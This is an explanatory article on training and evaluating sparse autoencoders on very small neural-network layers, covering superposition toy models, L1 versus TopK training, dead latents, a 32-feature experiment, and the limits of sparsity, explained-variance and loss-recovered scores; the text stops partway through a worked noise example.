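# Sparse Autoencoders on Very Small Hidden Layers: What Sparsity Scores Show and What They Do Not

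## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why use one on a very small layer?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of another neural network. It rewrites each set of those numbers as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a larger set it has learned. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal states. It became popular through work on language models, whose layers are hundreds or thousands of numbers wide. Researchers also use it on layers of two, eight, or a few dozen numbers, where the results are easier to check but people can also more easily read too much into them.

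### Neurons, directions and features

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of d numbers, one per neuron. This list is the layer's activation for that input, and it marks a point in d-dimensional space. Interpreting a layer one neuron at a time, by noting which inputs make each number large, often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

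Sometimes a neuron responds to more than one property only because of the choice of axes. Suppose a layer of two neurons has to carry two properties, a and b. The network could put a on one neuron and b on the other. It could also rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the neurons hold (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Both neurons then respond to both properties, but no information is lost, because rotating the axes back restores a and b exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to argue for examining the set of directions in the space, regardless of what the individual neurons do.

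A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and takes the value xᵢ on some input, the activation is the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ. It is harder to define "property". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. They found "any function" too loose, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. But the mixture also has a direction, and we can't tell from the geometry alone that it isn't a feature.

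The more interesting cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of any feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

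A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, even in a layer with a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron.

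### The toy model and its shapes

Elhage and colleagues built a very simple network in which superposition appears and every part of it is open to inspection. The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is a feature by construction. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

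h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenter chooses. Without the ReLU, the error is lowest when the network keeps the d most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how rarely the features occur.

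Two features in one dimension are enough to show why. Let W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only x₁ is active, h is positive, so the output ReLU(h) returns x₁ and the output ReLU(−h) returns zero. When only x₂ is active, the roles swap. The code fails when both are active because their values cancel, and two equal values give h = 0, the same as an empty input. Two features stored in opposite directions along one axis are called an antipodal pair. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. Keeping one feature and treating the other as always absent gives an expected squared error of p, whereas the antipodal pair gives 2p². At p = 0.05 that is 0.05 against 0.005, and the pair has the lower error whenever p is below one half. This advantage depends on the ReLU, since the best linear readout explains only half the variance of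 each feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained the model with two hidden dimensions on five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five as a pentagon.

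Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1 and all directions have length 1, the five readouts before the offset are 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so they cause no error. It would leave the 0.31 readouts in place, so the trained network suppresses them with a small negative offset and makes its directions slightly longer to compensate for the signal that the offset removes.

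How much room does each feature get? Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with an axis of its own scores 1. A member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. In larger models, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores of individual features clustered at these fractions and at a few others, such as 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neatness is at least partly peculiar to their model. The shapes also depend on the data. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, give a regular pentagon, but if one of them becomes rare enough the pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs and the rare feature disappears from the layer.

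### The sparse autoencoder

In the toy model anyone can read the feature directions off W. In most networks there is no such matrix to consult, only a large collection of activations, and the task is to work backwards from these to the directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − c) + bₑ)

ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Here h is an activation of the layer under study, c and bₑ are learned offsets, and z is the code, a list of m nonnegative numbers called latents. The encoder determines when each latent fires and how strongly, and the latent adds its decoder direction vₖ, scaled by that strength, to the reconstruction ĥ. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, which is overcomplete when m exceeds d. The toy model is also an autoencoder, but it packs many features into few dimensions, while the sparse autoencoder is trained to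 unpack them.

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activity in the code, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between the two. An overcomplete dictionary can usually build the same activation in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours those with the least total activity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the code. Some later designs replace the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only the k largest latents. Both versions compute the loss from the activations alone, without using the features or the output of the network under study.

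Sparse autoencoders grew out of sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex as a sparse code for natural images. In 2022, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover features planted in synthetic activations. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied sparse autoencoders to language models.

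### Why go small

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. They also looked for a number they could use to judge whether the autoencoder was working, as test loss is used for an ordinary model. They found none that satisfied them, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against.

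On a very small layer, the experimenter can list the features that an autoencoder should find. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the toy model with 32 features, 8 dimensions and 95% sparsity, giving each feature slightly less importance than the one before. The trained network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations. Because W can be inspected, Bal could score the dictionary against only the 22 features that the layer represents. Scoring against all 32 would wrongly penalize an autoencoder for not finding the 10 that the network dropped.

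Small layers are also easy to draw and quick to experiment on. In two dimensions every direction is an angle, so one picture can show both the true features and the dictionary, and a latent halfway between two features is easy to see. Bal's toy model trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and retraining the set-up and auditing two autoencoders takes about three minutes, so there is little reason to run an experiment only once. Repetition may also be necessary, because Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional toy models much harder to optimise than three-dimensional ones, and had to fit each several times and keep the best.

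Bal describes the figures from small layers as a calibration for the easy case, which is little evidence of how an autoencoder would perform on a production model. But small layers are sometimes the actual object of study, as in scientific networks and networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) fitted dictionaries of 512 latents to the 128-unit layers of equation-solving networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which two ReLU neurons per input can do, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

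### What a sparse code leaves open

An autoencoder with two latents, whose directions are +1 and −1, can exactly reconstruct every activation of a one-dimensional layer. It never needs more than one active latent, because every number is positive, negative or zero. On the antipodal layer described above, when the two features never occur together, each latent corresponds to one feature. If the layer's single number is instead a temperature in degrees Celsius, the same autoencoder yields a "warm" latent and a "frost" latent. The reconstruction is still perfect and the code is just as sparse, although the network represents one continuous quantity and may do nothing special at zero.

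A sparse autoencoder always produces a sparse code, so getting one doesn't show that its entries are features of the network rather than products of the method. Bricken and colleagues asked a similar question about language models, whether they are in some sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did not commit to an answer. The worry is also practical, because in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on language models with random weights and on trained ones.

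Much of the confusion comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

Sparsity is a property of the code alone. We can check it by counting the active latents, and the average number per input is called L0. The temperature example passes this check, so passing it is only weak evidence about a small layer.

The claim that the dictionary's directions match features in the data is about geometry, and testing it requires something outside the autoencoder to compare them with. If the features were planted, the directions can be compared with them directly. Bal counts a feature as recovered if some decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, where 1 means that the two lie along the same line. Good reconstruction is not enough to show that the features were recovered, since Conjecture found that autoencoders with too weak a penalty can reconstruct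 planted data well and still recover the features badly.

The strongest claim is that the network derives the variables from its input and uses them in later layers. In the simplest absolute-value network, with one input and two neurons, these computed variables are the positive and negative parts of x, which the output layer adds together. If a latent stands for the positive part, setting it to zero (ablation) should ruin the answer for positive inputs and leave it unchanged for negative ones. Forcing the latent to a chosen value (steering) should raise the output by a predictable amount. Neither prediction follows from the latent's direction. In Bal's better autoencoder, for example, two of the 22 recovered features each had a latent that matched the feature's direction with a cosine above 0.999 but never fired when the feature was present.

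Shi and colleagues propose a finer division into six levels, from "some decoder can read this feature better than chance" to "this account predicts behaviour that it was not fitted to". They warn that meeting one level does not imply meeting the levels below it. In particular, recovering a direction in the network's activations does not establish how the network uses it. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, report an example from a model trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector. They identified a set of physical concepts in the model's internal representation and validated the set with held-out tests, controls for nuisance variables and repeated dictionary trainings. When they intervened on those concepts, they found that the part of the model that estimates the neutrino's direction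 of travel made almost no use of them.

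## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or eight dimensions?

The usual training recipe comes from work on language models, mainly by Bricken and colleagues. Most of it works unchanged on a very small layer, but some steps fail and a few default settings make no sense at that size.

### Preparing the activations

Training starts with running the network on many inputs and recording the layer's activation for each. Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages of text, took the activations at 250 positions in each passage, and shuffled them so that every batch drew on many passages. They also avoided using the same activation twice, which is easy with a toy model because the experimenter can generate new inputs throughout training.

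The network under study must finish training before the autoencoder is trained on it, and this takes longer than expected when features are rare. Bal trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension and superposition brought no benefit. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features still shared dimensions at 95% sparsity, and about 82% did at 99% sparsity. After 8,000 steps, none did. A rare feature appears in few batches, so its weights get few useful updates. An autoencoder trained on the network at 1,500 steps would have been separating overlaps that more training removes.

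The offset c centres the activations. If they cluster around a point away from the origin, some latents have to fire on nearly every input to supply that point. Subtracting c before the encoder and adding it back after the decoder avoids this. Bricken and colleagues start c at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and let training adjust it. The subtraction isn't strictly necessary, since Wₑ(h − c) + bₑ equals Wₑh + (bₑ − Wₑc) and the encoder offset can absorb the difference. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) leaves it out and keeps only the offset after the decoder. It also multiplies all the activations by one constant, chosen to make their average length √d, so that a given penalty λ has roughly the same effect on different layers.

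Other kinds of normalisation can remove most of the information in a small layer's activations. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) normalise activations from the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4 by subtracting the mean of each activation's coordinates and then scaling the result to length 1. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, this removes only one direction and the overall length. In two dimensions, the subtraction turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2), which puts every activation on a single line, and the scaling then leaves only two distinct points.

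### Choosing the width, and a forward pass by hand

The dictionary's width is a guess about how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries from 1 to 256 times as wide as the layer, and Bal used one 16 times as wide. A wider dictionary is not always better. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses one latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the space, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". In two dimensions, 36 evenly spaced latents come close to this, because every activation is within 5 degrees of one of them.

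When the features are known, the experimenter can set the autoencoder's width to the number of features. For example, the toy model's pentagon has five feature directions of length 1, so the autoencoder can have five latents with these same decoder directions, v₁ to v₅. The five directions sum to zero, so if the features are equally common and equally strong, the activations average zero and c can be zero too. In this example, latent k has encoder weights 1.447vₖ and an encoder offset of −0.447.

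Now suppose that only feature 1 is active, with value 1, so that h = v₁. Each latent multiplies 1.447 by the cosine of the angle between its direction and v₁, and then subtracts 0.447:

- Latent 1: 1.447 × 1 − 0.447 = 1
- Latents 2 and 5, at 72 degrees: 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0
- Latents 3 and 4, at 144 degrees: 1.447 × (−0.809) − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0

The code is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the reconstruction is 1 × v₁, which equals h. The reconstruction error is zero, L0 for this input is 1, and the L1 penalty is λ.

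The two constants follow from requiring the correct latent to equal 1 and its neighbours to equal 0. If s is the encoder's scale and t is its offset, then s + t = 1 and 0.309s + t = 0, so s = 1.447 and t = −0.447. If the encoder used the plain directions with no offset, each neighbour would have the value 0.309. Three latents would then be active, and the reconstruction would be 1.19v₁ instead of v₁.

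This is one reason to give the encoder and decoder separate weights. The encoder has to distinguish a feature from its neighbours, while the decoder has to reproduce the feature's direction. In their language model, Bricken and colleagues found that when latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, which reduced the confusion between them.

However, the offset distorts latent 1's activation. When feature 1 has value x, the activation is 1.447x − 0.447, which equals x only at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the activation is 0.28 instead of 0.5, and below x = 0.309 it is zero.

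### An L1 penalty or TopK

The L1 penalty can be lowered without making the code any sparser. In the pentagon example, if we make every decoder direction ten times longer and divide the encoder weights and offsets by ten, latent 1's activation falls from 1 to 0.1. It still adds 0.1 × 10v₁ = v₁ to the reconstruction. The reconstruction and the set of active latents are unchanged, but the penalty falls from λ to 0.1λ. Repeating this rescaling would bring the penalty as close to zero as we like.

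Bricken and colleagues reset each decoder direction to length 1 after every training step, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. They also remove the part of each gradient that would only change a direction's length, which lowered the loss slightly. Anthropic later let the lengths vary but included them in the penalty, which became λ(z₁‖v₁‖ + … + zₘ‖vₘ‖). In the example, an activation of 0.1 with a direction of length 10 then has the same penalty as an activation of 1 with a direction of length 1. Anthropic considered this the most important change in its 2024 training method.

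Neither repair removes a second problem, called shrinkage. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and no other latent is involved. The feature has value a, and the latent's activation z only has to minimise

(a − z)² + λz.

The objective is minimized at z = a − λ/2, so the best activation is always smaller than the feature's strength a. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.95, one of strength 0.1 gets 0.05, and any feature weaker than 0.05 gets zero. Increasing λ makes the code sparser and the underestimate larger.

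TopK removes the penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. Lengthening the decoder directions no longer lowers the loss, which makes the unit-length rule optional. Gao and colleagues kept the rule because it improved reconstruction. TopK also lets the experimenter set L0 directly, whereas reaching a chosen L0 by adjusting λ takes trial and error.

On the pentagon, TopK with k = 1 needs neither the enlarged encoder weights nor the offset. With the plain directions as encoder weights, feature 1 at value x gives x on latent 1 and 0.309x on its neighbours. TopK keeps only the largest latent, so it discards the neighbours and the reconstruction is exact at every strength. The method's weakness is that k is fixed. With k = 1, a single latent has to represent two features whenever both are active, while a k that is too large leaves room for latents that correspond to nothing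 in the input. Gao and colleagues name the fixed k as a limitation and would rather constrain only the average number of active latents.

A small layer also leaves far fewer useful values of k. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so k = 32 is far below that number, but on an eight-dimensional layer even k = 4 is half of it.

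### Dead latents and bad minima

Researchers call a latent dead when it stops firing. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss provides no gradient for improving it. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in large autoencoders. A wide dictionary on a small layer can lose some latents and still have enough for every feature, but with five latents for five features, each dead latent leaves a feature without a latent of its own.

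*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example. Two features, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), almost never occur together. The autoencoder has two latents, so it could reconstruct both features perfectly by using one latent for each. Suppose instead that latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), and all of latent 2's weights are zero. Latent 1 then fires for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), giving a squared error of ½ per feature and 1 in total.

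Training can stay stuck here. Latent 2 never fires, so it receives no gradient. Changing latent 1 alone can't bring the total below 1, because one direction can't reproduce two perpendicular ones. The code looks excellent if judged by sparsity, since exactly one latent is active per input, but that latent does not distinguish the two features.

Bricken and colleagues revived inactive latents by resampling them. At four points during training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew an input at random, favouring inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, and pointed the latent's encoder and decoder weights at it. They scaled the new encoder weights to a fifth of the average length among live latents, so that the revived latent would fire weakly at first and disturb the others little.

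In the example of Tang and colleagues with a plain ReLU encoder, resampling might set latent 2's decoder direction to (1, 0) and its encoder weights to (0.28, 0). The reconstruction of feature 1 then moves from (½, ½) to (0.78, ½), its error falls from 0.5 to 0.30, and latent 2 receives a gradient. With TopK and k = 1, the same reset would have no effect, because TopK keeps only the largest activation, and latent 1's is still 1 while latent 2's is 0.28.

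Gao and colleagues avoid this obstacle with an auxiliary loss. They use the dead latents with the largest values to reconstruct the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and add the error of this second reconstruction to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. The dead latents then compete only with one another. Gao and colleagues also initialize each latent's encoder parallel to its decoder. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. Bal uses a simplified version of the same auxiliary loss.

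A later recipe, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), adds a small penalty for latents that do not fire. It also sets the starting offsets so that each latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of the inputs, where m is the number of latents. This fraction is 1% for a million latents, but the formula gives about 78 for 128 latents. A fraction of the inputs cannot exceed 1, so anyone working on a small layer has to choose another starting rate.

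Even when every latent is alive, training may settle in a poor arrangement, and this seems more likely in low dimensions. The best evidence comes from toy networks rather than sparse autoencoders. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trouble with two hidden dimensions that Elhage and colleagues had, and reports that above three dimensions the results depended much less on the details of training. The same probably applies to autoencoders, likely because a decoder direction of fixed length in a plane can only move around a circle. To reach an uncovered feature, it may have to pass through a direction that another latent already covers, whereas in three or more dimensions it can go around.

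The last step is therefore to repeat the training with several random seeds. Keeping the run with the lowest loss is a sensible way to look for the best solution, but it hides how often training misses it, so the spread across runs is worth reporting too.

### Thirty-two features in eight dimensions

Bal's experiment applies most of this recipe to the eight-dimensional network introduced earlier, which kept 22 of its 32 features. Each feature counted 0.9 times as much as the previous one in the network's training loss, so even the most important of the 10 dropped features counted only about a tenth as much as the first.

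Bal trained the 128-latent autoencoders using four values of λ for the L1 penalty and four values of k for TopK, with three seeds per setting. The recovery score is the share of the 22 kept features that at least one decoder direction matches at the 0.90 threshold. The table gives means over seeds, with standard deviations for recovery.

| Method | Setting | L0 | Reconstruction error | Recovery |
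|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.00309 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| L1 | λ = 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.00334 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| L1 | λ = 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.00515 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| L1 | λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.01427 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.00031 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.00060 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| TopK | k = 6 | 6.00 | 0.00166 | 0.53 ± 0.13 |
| TopK | k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.01064 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

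Within each method, the settings with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features, and the autoencoder with the lowest error overall had the worst dictionary in the table. TopK with k = 13 had about 1/34 the error of TopK with k = 4, but it recovered only two or three of the 22 features on average, while k = 4 recovered all of them in every run.

Bal concludes that TopK beats L1 at every sparsity tested. The table supports this for reconstruction error, and Gao and colleagues found the same advantage in language models. The evidence on recovery is narrower. At an L0 of about 4, TopK scored 1.00 and L1 scored 0.77, though the comparison isn't exact because the L1 autoencoder used slightly more latents. At an L0 of 8 or more, both methods recovered at most about a quarter of the features, and the differences between them are within the noise, with three runs per setting.

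To measure how much of L1's higher error comes from shrinkage, Bal repeated a test that Gao and colleagues had used on language models. The test freezes a trained autoencoder's decoder and its choice of active latents for each input, then adjusts only the strengths of those latents, keeping them nonnegative, to minimize reconstruction error. If the L1 penalty has been holding the strengths down, they should rise.

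On 5,000 new activations, refining the L1 autoencoder with λ = 0.1 closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap and raised the active strengths by 22.5% on average. For TopK with k = 4, refinement closed 64.8% of the gap but changed the average strength by only −0.05%. The TopK encoder was also inaccurate, as expected from a single linear step followed by a cut-off, but its errors were not consistently in one direction. An L1 autoencoder's activations are a biased measure of how strongly a feature is present, which matters when setting a threshold on them.

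Applying these percentages to the errors in the table would leave errors of about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. These estimates are rough because the table averages over three runs and the refinement used a separate batch. They suggest that shrinkage could explain all of L1's extra error relative to TopK at that sparsity in this small model. In the language models that Gao and colleagues tested, refinement closed only part of the gap between the methods. Refinement can't improve L1's recovery score, since it doesn't change the decoder directions.

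None of the tested values of k matches the average number of active features. With 32 features each present 5% of the time, an average input contains 1.6 of them, and only 1.1 of the 22 that the network kept. About a third of the inputs contain none of the 22, but the k = 4 autoencoder had an average L0 of 4.00, so it must have used four latents on almost all of those inputs too. Four latents are enough for nearly every input, since more than four of the kept features occur together only about 0.4% of the time, but usually most of the four are not needed. Bal did not test k = 1 or k = 2, so the perfect score at k = 4 does not show that four is the best choice. The mismatch matters because, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues, a wrong L0 can itself lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong features.

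One independent researcher ran the experiment on one small synthetic network. The difference between k = 4 and k = 13 is far larger than the variation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. The exact scores are less likely to hold in other setups, because they depend on the 0.90 threshold, on a dictionary nearly six times as large as the number of kept features, and on features that occur independently of one another.

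## What do sparsity and reconstruction scores measure?

Researchers rely on sparsity and reconstruction scores because they rarely have known features to check against, even though the worst dictionary in Bal's experiment had the lowest reconstruction error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, call the training objective "only a substitute" for the real goal of finding meaningful features. The usual scores have the same weakness, since they mostly measure what training already optimises. All of them can improve without the features getting any better, and this happens easily on a small layer.

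### Counting active latents

With TopK, the experimenter chooses L0, the average number of active latents, so a low value is not a finding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that, on average, a fraction 0.0078 of the latents was active, which is the chosen k (32) divided by the chosen width (4,096). This match confirms that the software worked, but it is not evidence about the speech model. With an L1 penalty, a larger λ usually lowers L0.

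L0 also ignores how strongly a latent fires. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that it treats a tiny value the same as a large one. If a latent fires at 0.001 on every input, setting it to zero lowers L0 by 1 but barely changes the reconstruction.

The share of zeros in the code is 1 − L0/m, so it depends on the dictionary's width m. Four active latents give 75% zeros in a dictionary of 16, 96.9% in one of 128 and 99.6% in one of 1,024. Even adding latents that never fire raises the share. On an eight-dimensional layer, a code that is 96.9% zeros can still have four active latents, half the number of dimensions in the activation.

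More complex formulas have the same problem. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen sparsity measures and recommended the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. One of their criteria is that adding zeros to a list should raise its sparsity score. That is sensible for many signals, but in an autoencoder the number of extra zeros depends on how many latents the designer chose. If four of 128 latents are equally active and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − 4/128, or 0.969, which is the same as the share of zeros.

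L0 divided by d, the number of active latents per dimension of the layer, is a more useful figure to report. It should be compared with the figure for an autoencoder that has two latents per axis, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. Their activations are ReLU(hᵢ) and ReLU(−hᵢ), where hᵢ is the activation's coordinate on that axis. This is the "warm" and "frost" autoencoder repeated on every axis. Its 2d latents reconstruct every possible vector exactly, and at most d of them are active at once because a coordinate can't be both positive and negative, so L0/d is at most 1. Shental (2011), in *Sparse Representation of White Gaussian Noise with Application to L0-Norm Decoding*, similarly observes that with a random dictionary, even incompressible noise can be represented exactly using as many entries as dimensions.

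When L0/d is 1 or more, good reconstruction can be explained without reference to features. Bal's L1 autoencoder with λ = 0.003 had an L0/d of 1.8, although 88.5% of its code was zero. The ratio was 0.5 for Bal's best autoencoder and 0.04 for an autoencoder with k = 32 on GPT-2 small.

The ratio can be misleading when a layer has fewer effective dimensions than neurons. If the activations of eight neurons all lie close to a plane, the layer effectively has two dimensions, so four active latents are twice the number of effective dimensions, even though they are half the number of neurons. The ratio also leaves out the dictionary's width, m, which matters a great deal in low dimensions and should be reported with it.

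### The L1 norm

The L1 penalty is λ times the L1 norm of the code, averaged over inputs. This norm depends on the layer's units. Multiplying every activation of the layer by ten multiplies the L1 norm by ten and leaves L0 unchanged. Shrinkage also lowers the L1 norm, even if the same latents fire on the same inputs.

A wider dictionary lowers the L1 norm even when reconstruction is exact and decoder directions have length 1. Take activations of length 1 that point in random directions in a plane. Four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct them with an average L1 norm of 4/π, or 1.27. Eight evenly spaced latents need 1.05 and sixteen need 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. The improvement comes only from having latents closer to the activations.

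### Explained variance

Reconstruction error has units too, so researchers usually divide it by the variance of the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the mean. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus this score. The denominator has to be the variance around the mean. If it were the average of ‖h‖², the offset c alone would produce a high score when the activations clustered far from the origin.

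Explained variance tends to rise with the number of active latents and with the total number of latents. It can also be high because most of the variance lies in one direction. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has a variance of 99 along its first axis and 1 along its second. An autoencoder that reproduces only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information in the second.

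*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single high-variance direction can greatly inflate explained variance in language models. In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% unexplained outside the direction of greatest variance. If that direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported unexplained fraction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The problem is easy to check for in a small layer, because the experimenter can compute explained variance separately along each of its few principal axes.

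### Loss recovered

Explained variance counts every direction in proportion to its variance, but the network may depend heavily on a direction with little variance. A different test puts the reconstruction ĥ back into the network in place of h, runs the remaining layers and measures the network's loss. The result is usually a fraction:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

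L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the layer's activations. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to improve sparse autoencoders, reports this score alongside explained variance for language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as the increase in loss from reconstruction divided by the increase from zeroing. That is one minus the formula above, so readers need to check which direction the scale runs.

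The loss-recovered score can be misleading because it uses replacing the layer's values with zeros as its baseline. Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose value averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network should output that value. The original network has no error. Replacing the neuron's value with zero gives an average squared error of 10² + 1 = 101, and replacing it with the constant 10 gives an error of 1. An autoencoder whose latents are all dead can still output the constant 10 through its offset, so it recovers 100/101 of the loss, or 99%.

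The same weakness affects large models. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report this equivalent compute, which has no obvious counterpart for a toy network.

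On a small layer, the simplest fix is to replace the activations with their mean instead of zeros. The autoencoder with dead latents then recovers 0%. Makelov and colleagues use mean replacement as the baseline for a test that removes the reconstruction and keeps the error. They feed the network h − ĥ plus the average reconstruction and measure how much worse it performs. If the network still does the task well, the information it needs was in the part that the autoencoder missed.

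Loss recovered, with the mean as the baseline, can reveal failures that explained variance misses. If the network's output depends only on the small coordinate in the 99-to-1 layer, the autoencoder that drops this coordinate explains 99% of the variance but recovers none of the loss. A high score is still not evidence of features, because the dictionary of positive and negative axes reconstructs h exactly and therefore recovers 100% of the loss in any network.

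### Noise with no features

The axis dictionary gets its perfect scores by using up to d latents at once. In two dimensions, even the strictest limit, one active latent, is not enough to reveal the dictionary's weakness.

Suppose the layer's two numbers are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The activations then form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no direction is special and there are no features to find. The autoencoder has eight latents, whose decoder directions have length 1 and are 45 degrees apart. Its encoder weights are the same directions, its offsets are zero, and it applies TopK with k = 1.

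An activation of length r lies at an angle θ from the nearest decoder direction. Before TopK, each latent's value is r times the cosine of the angle between its decoder direction and the activation, so the nearest latent has the largest value and TopK keeps it. The reconstruction lies along that latent's direction and has length r cos θ. The error is the perpendicular remainder, of length r sin θ. The activation's squared length is therefore the sum of an explained part, r² cos² θ, and a missed part, r² sin² θ.

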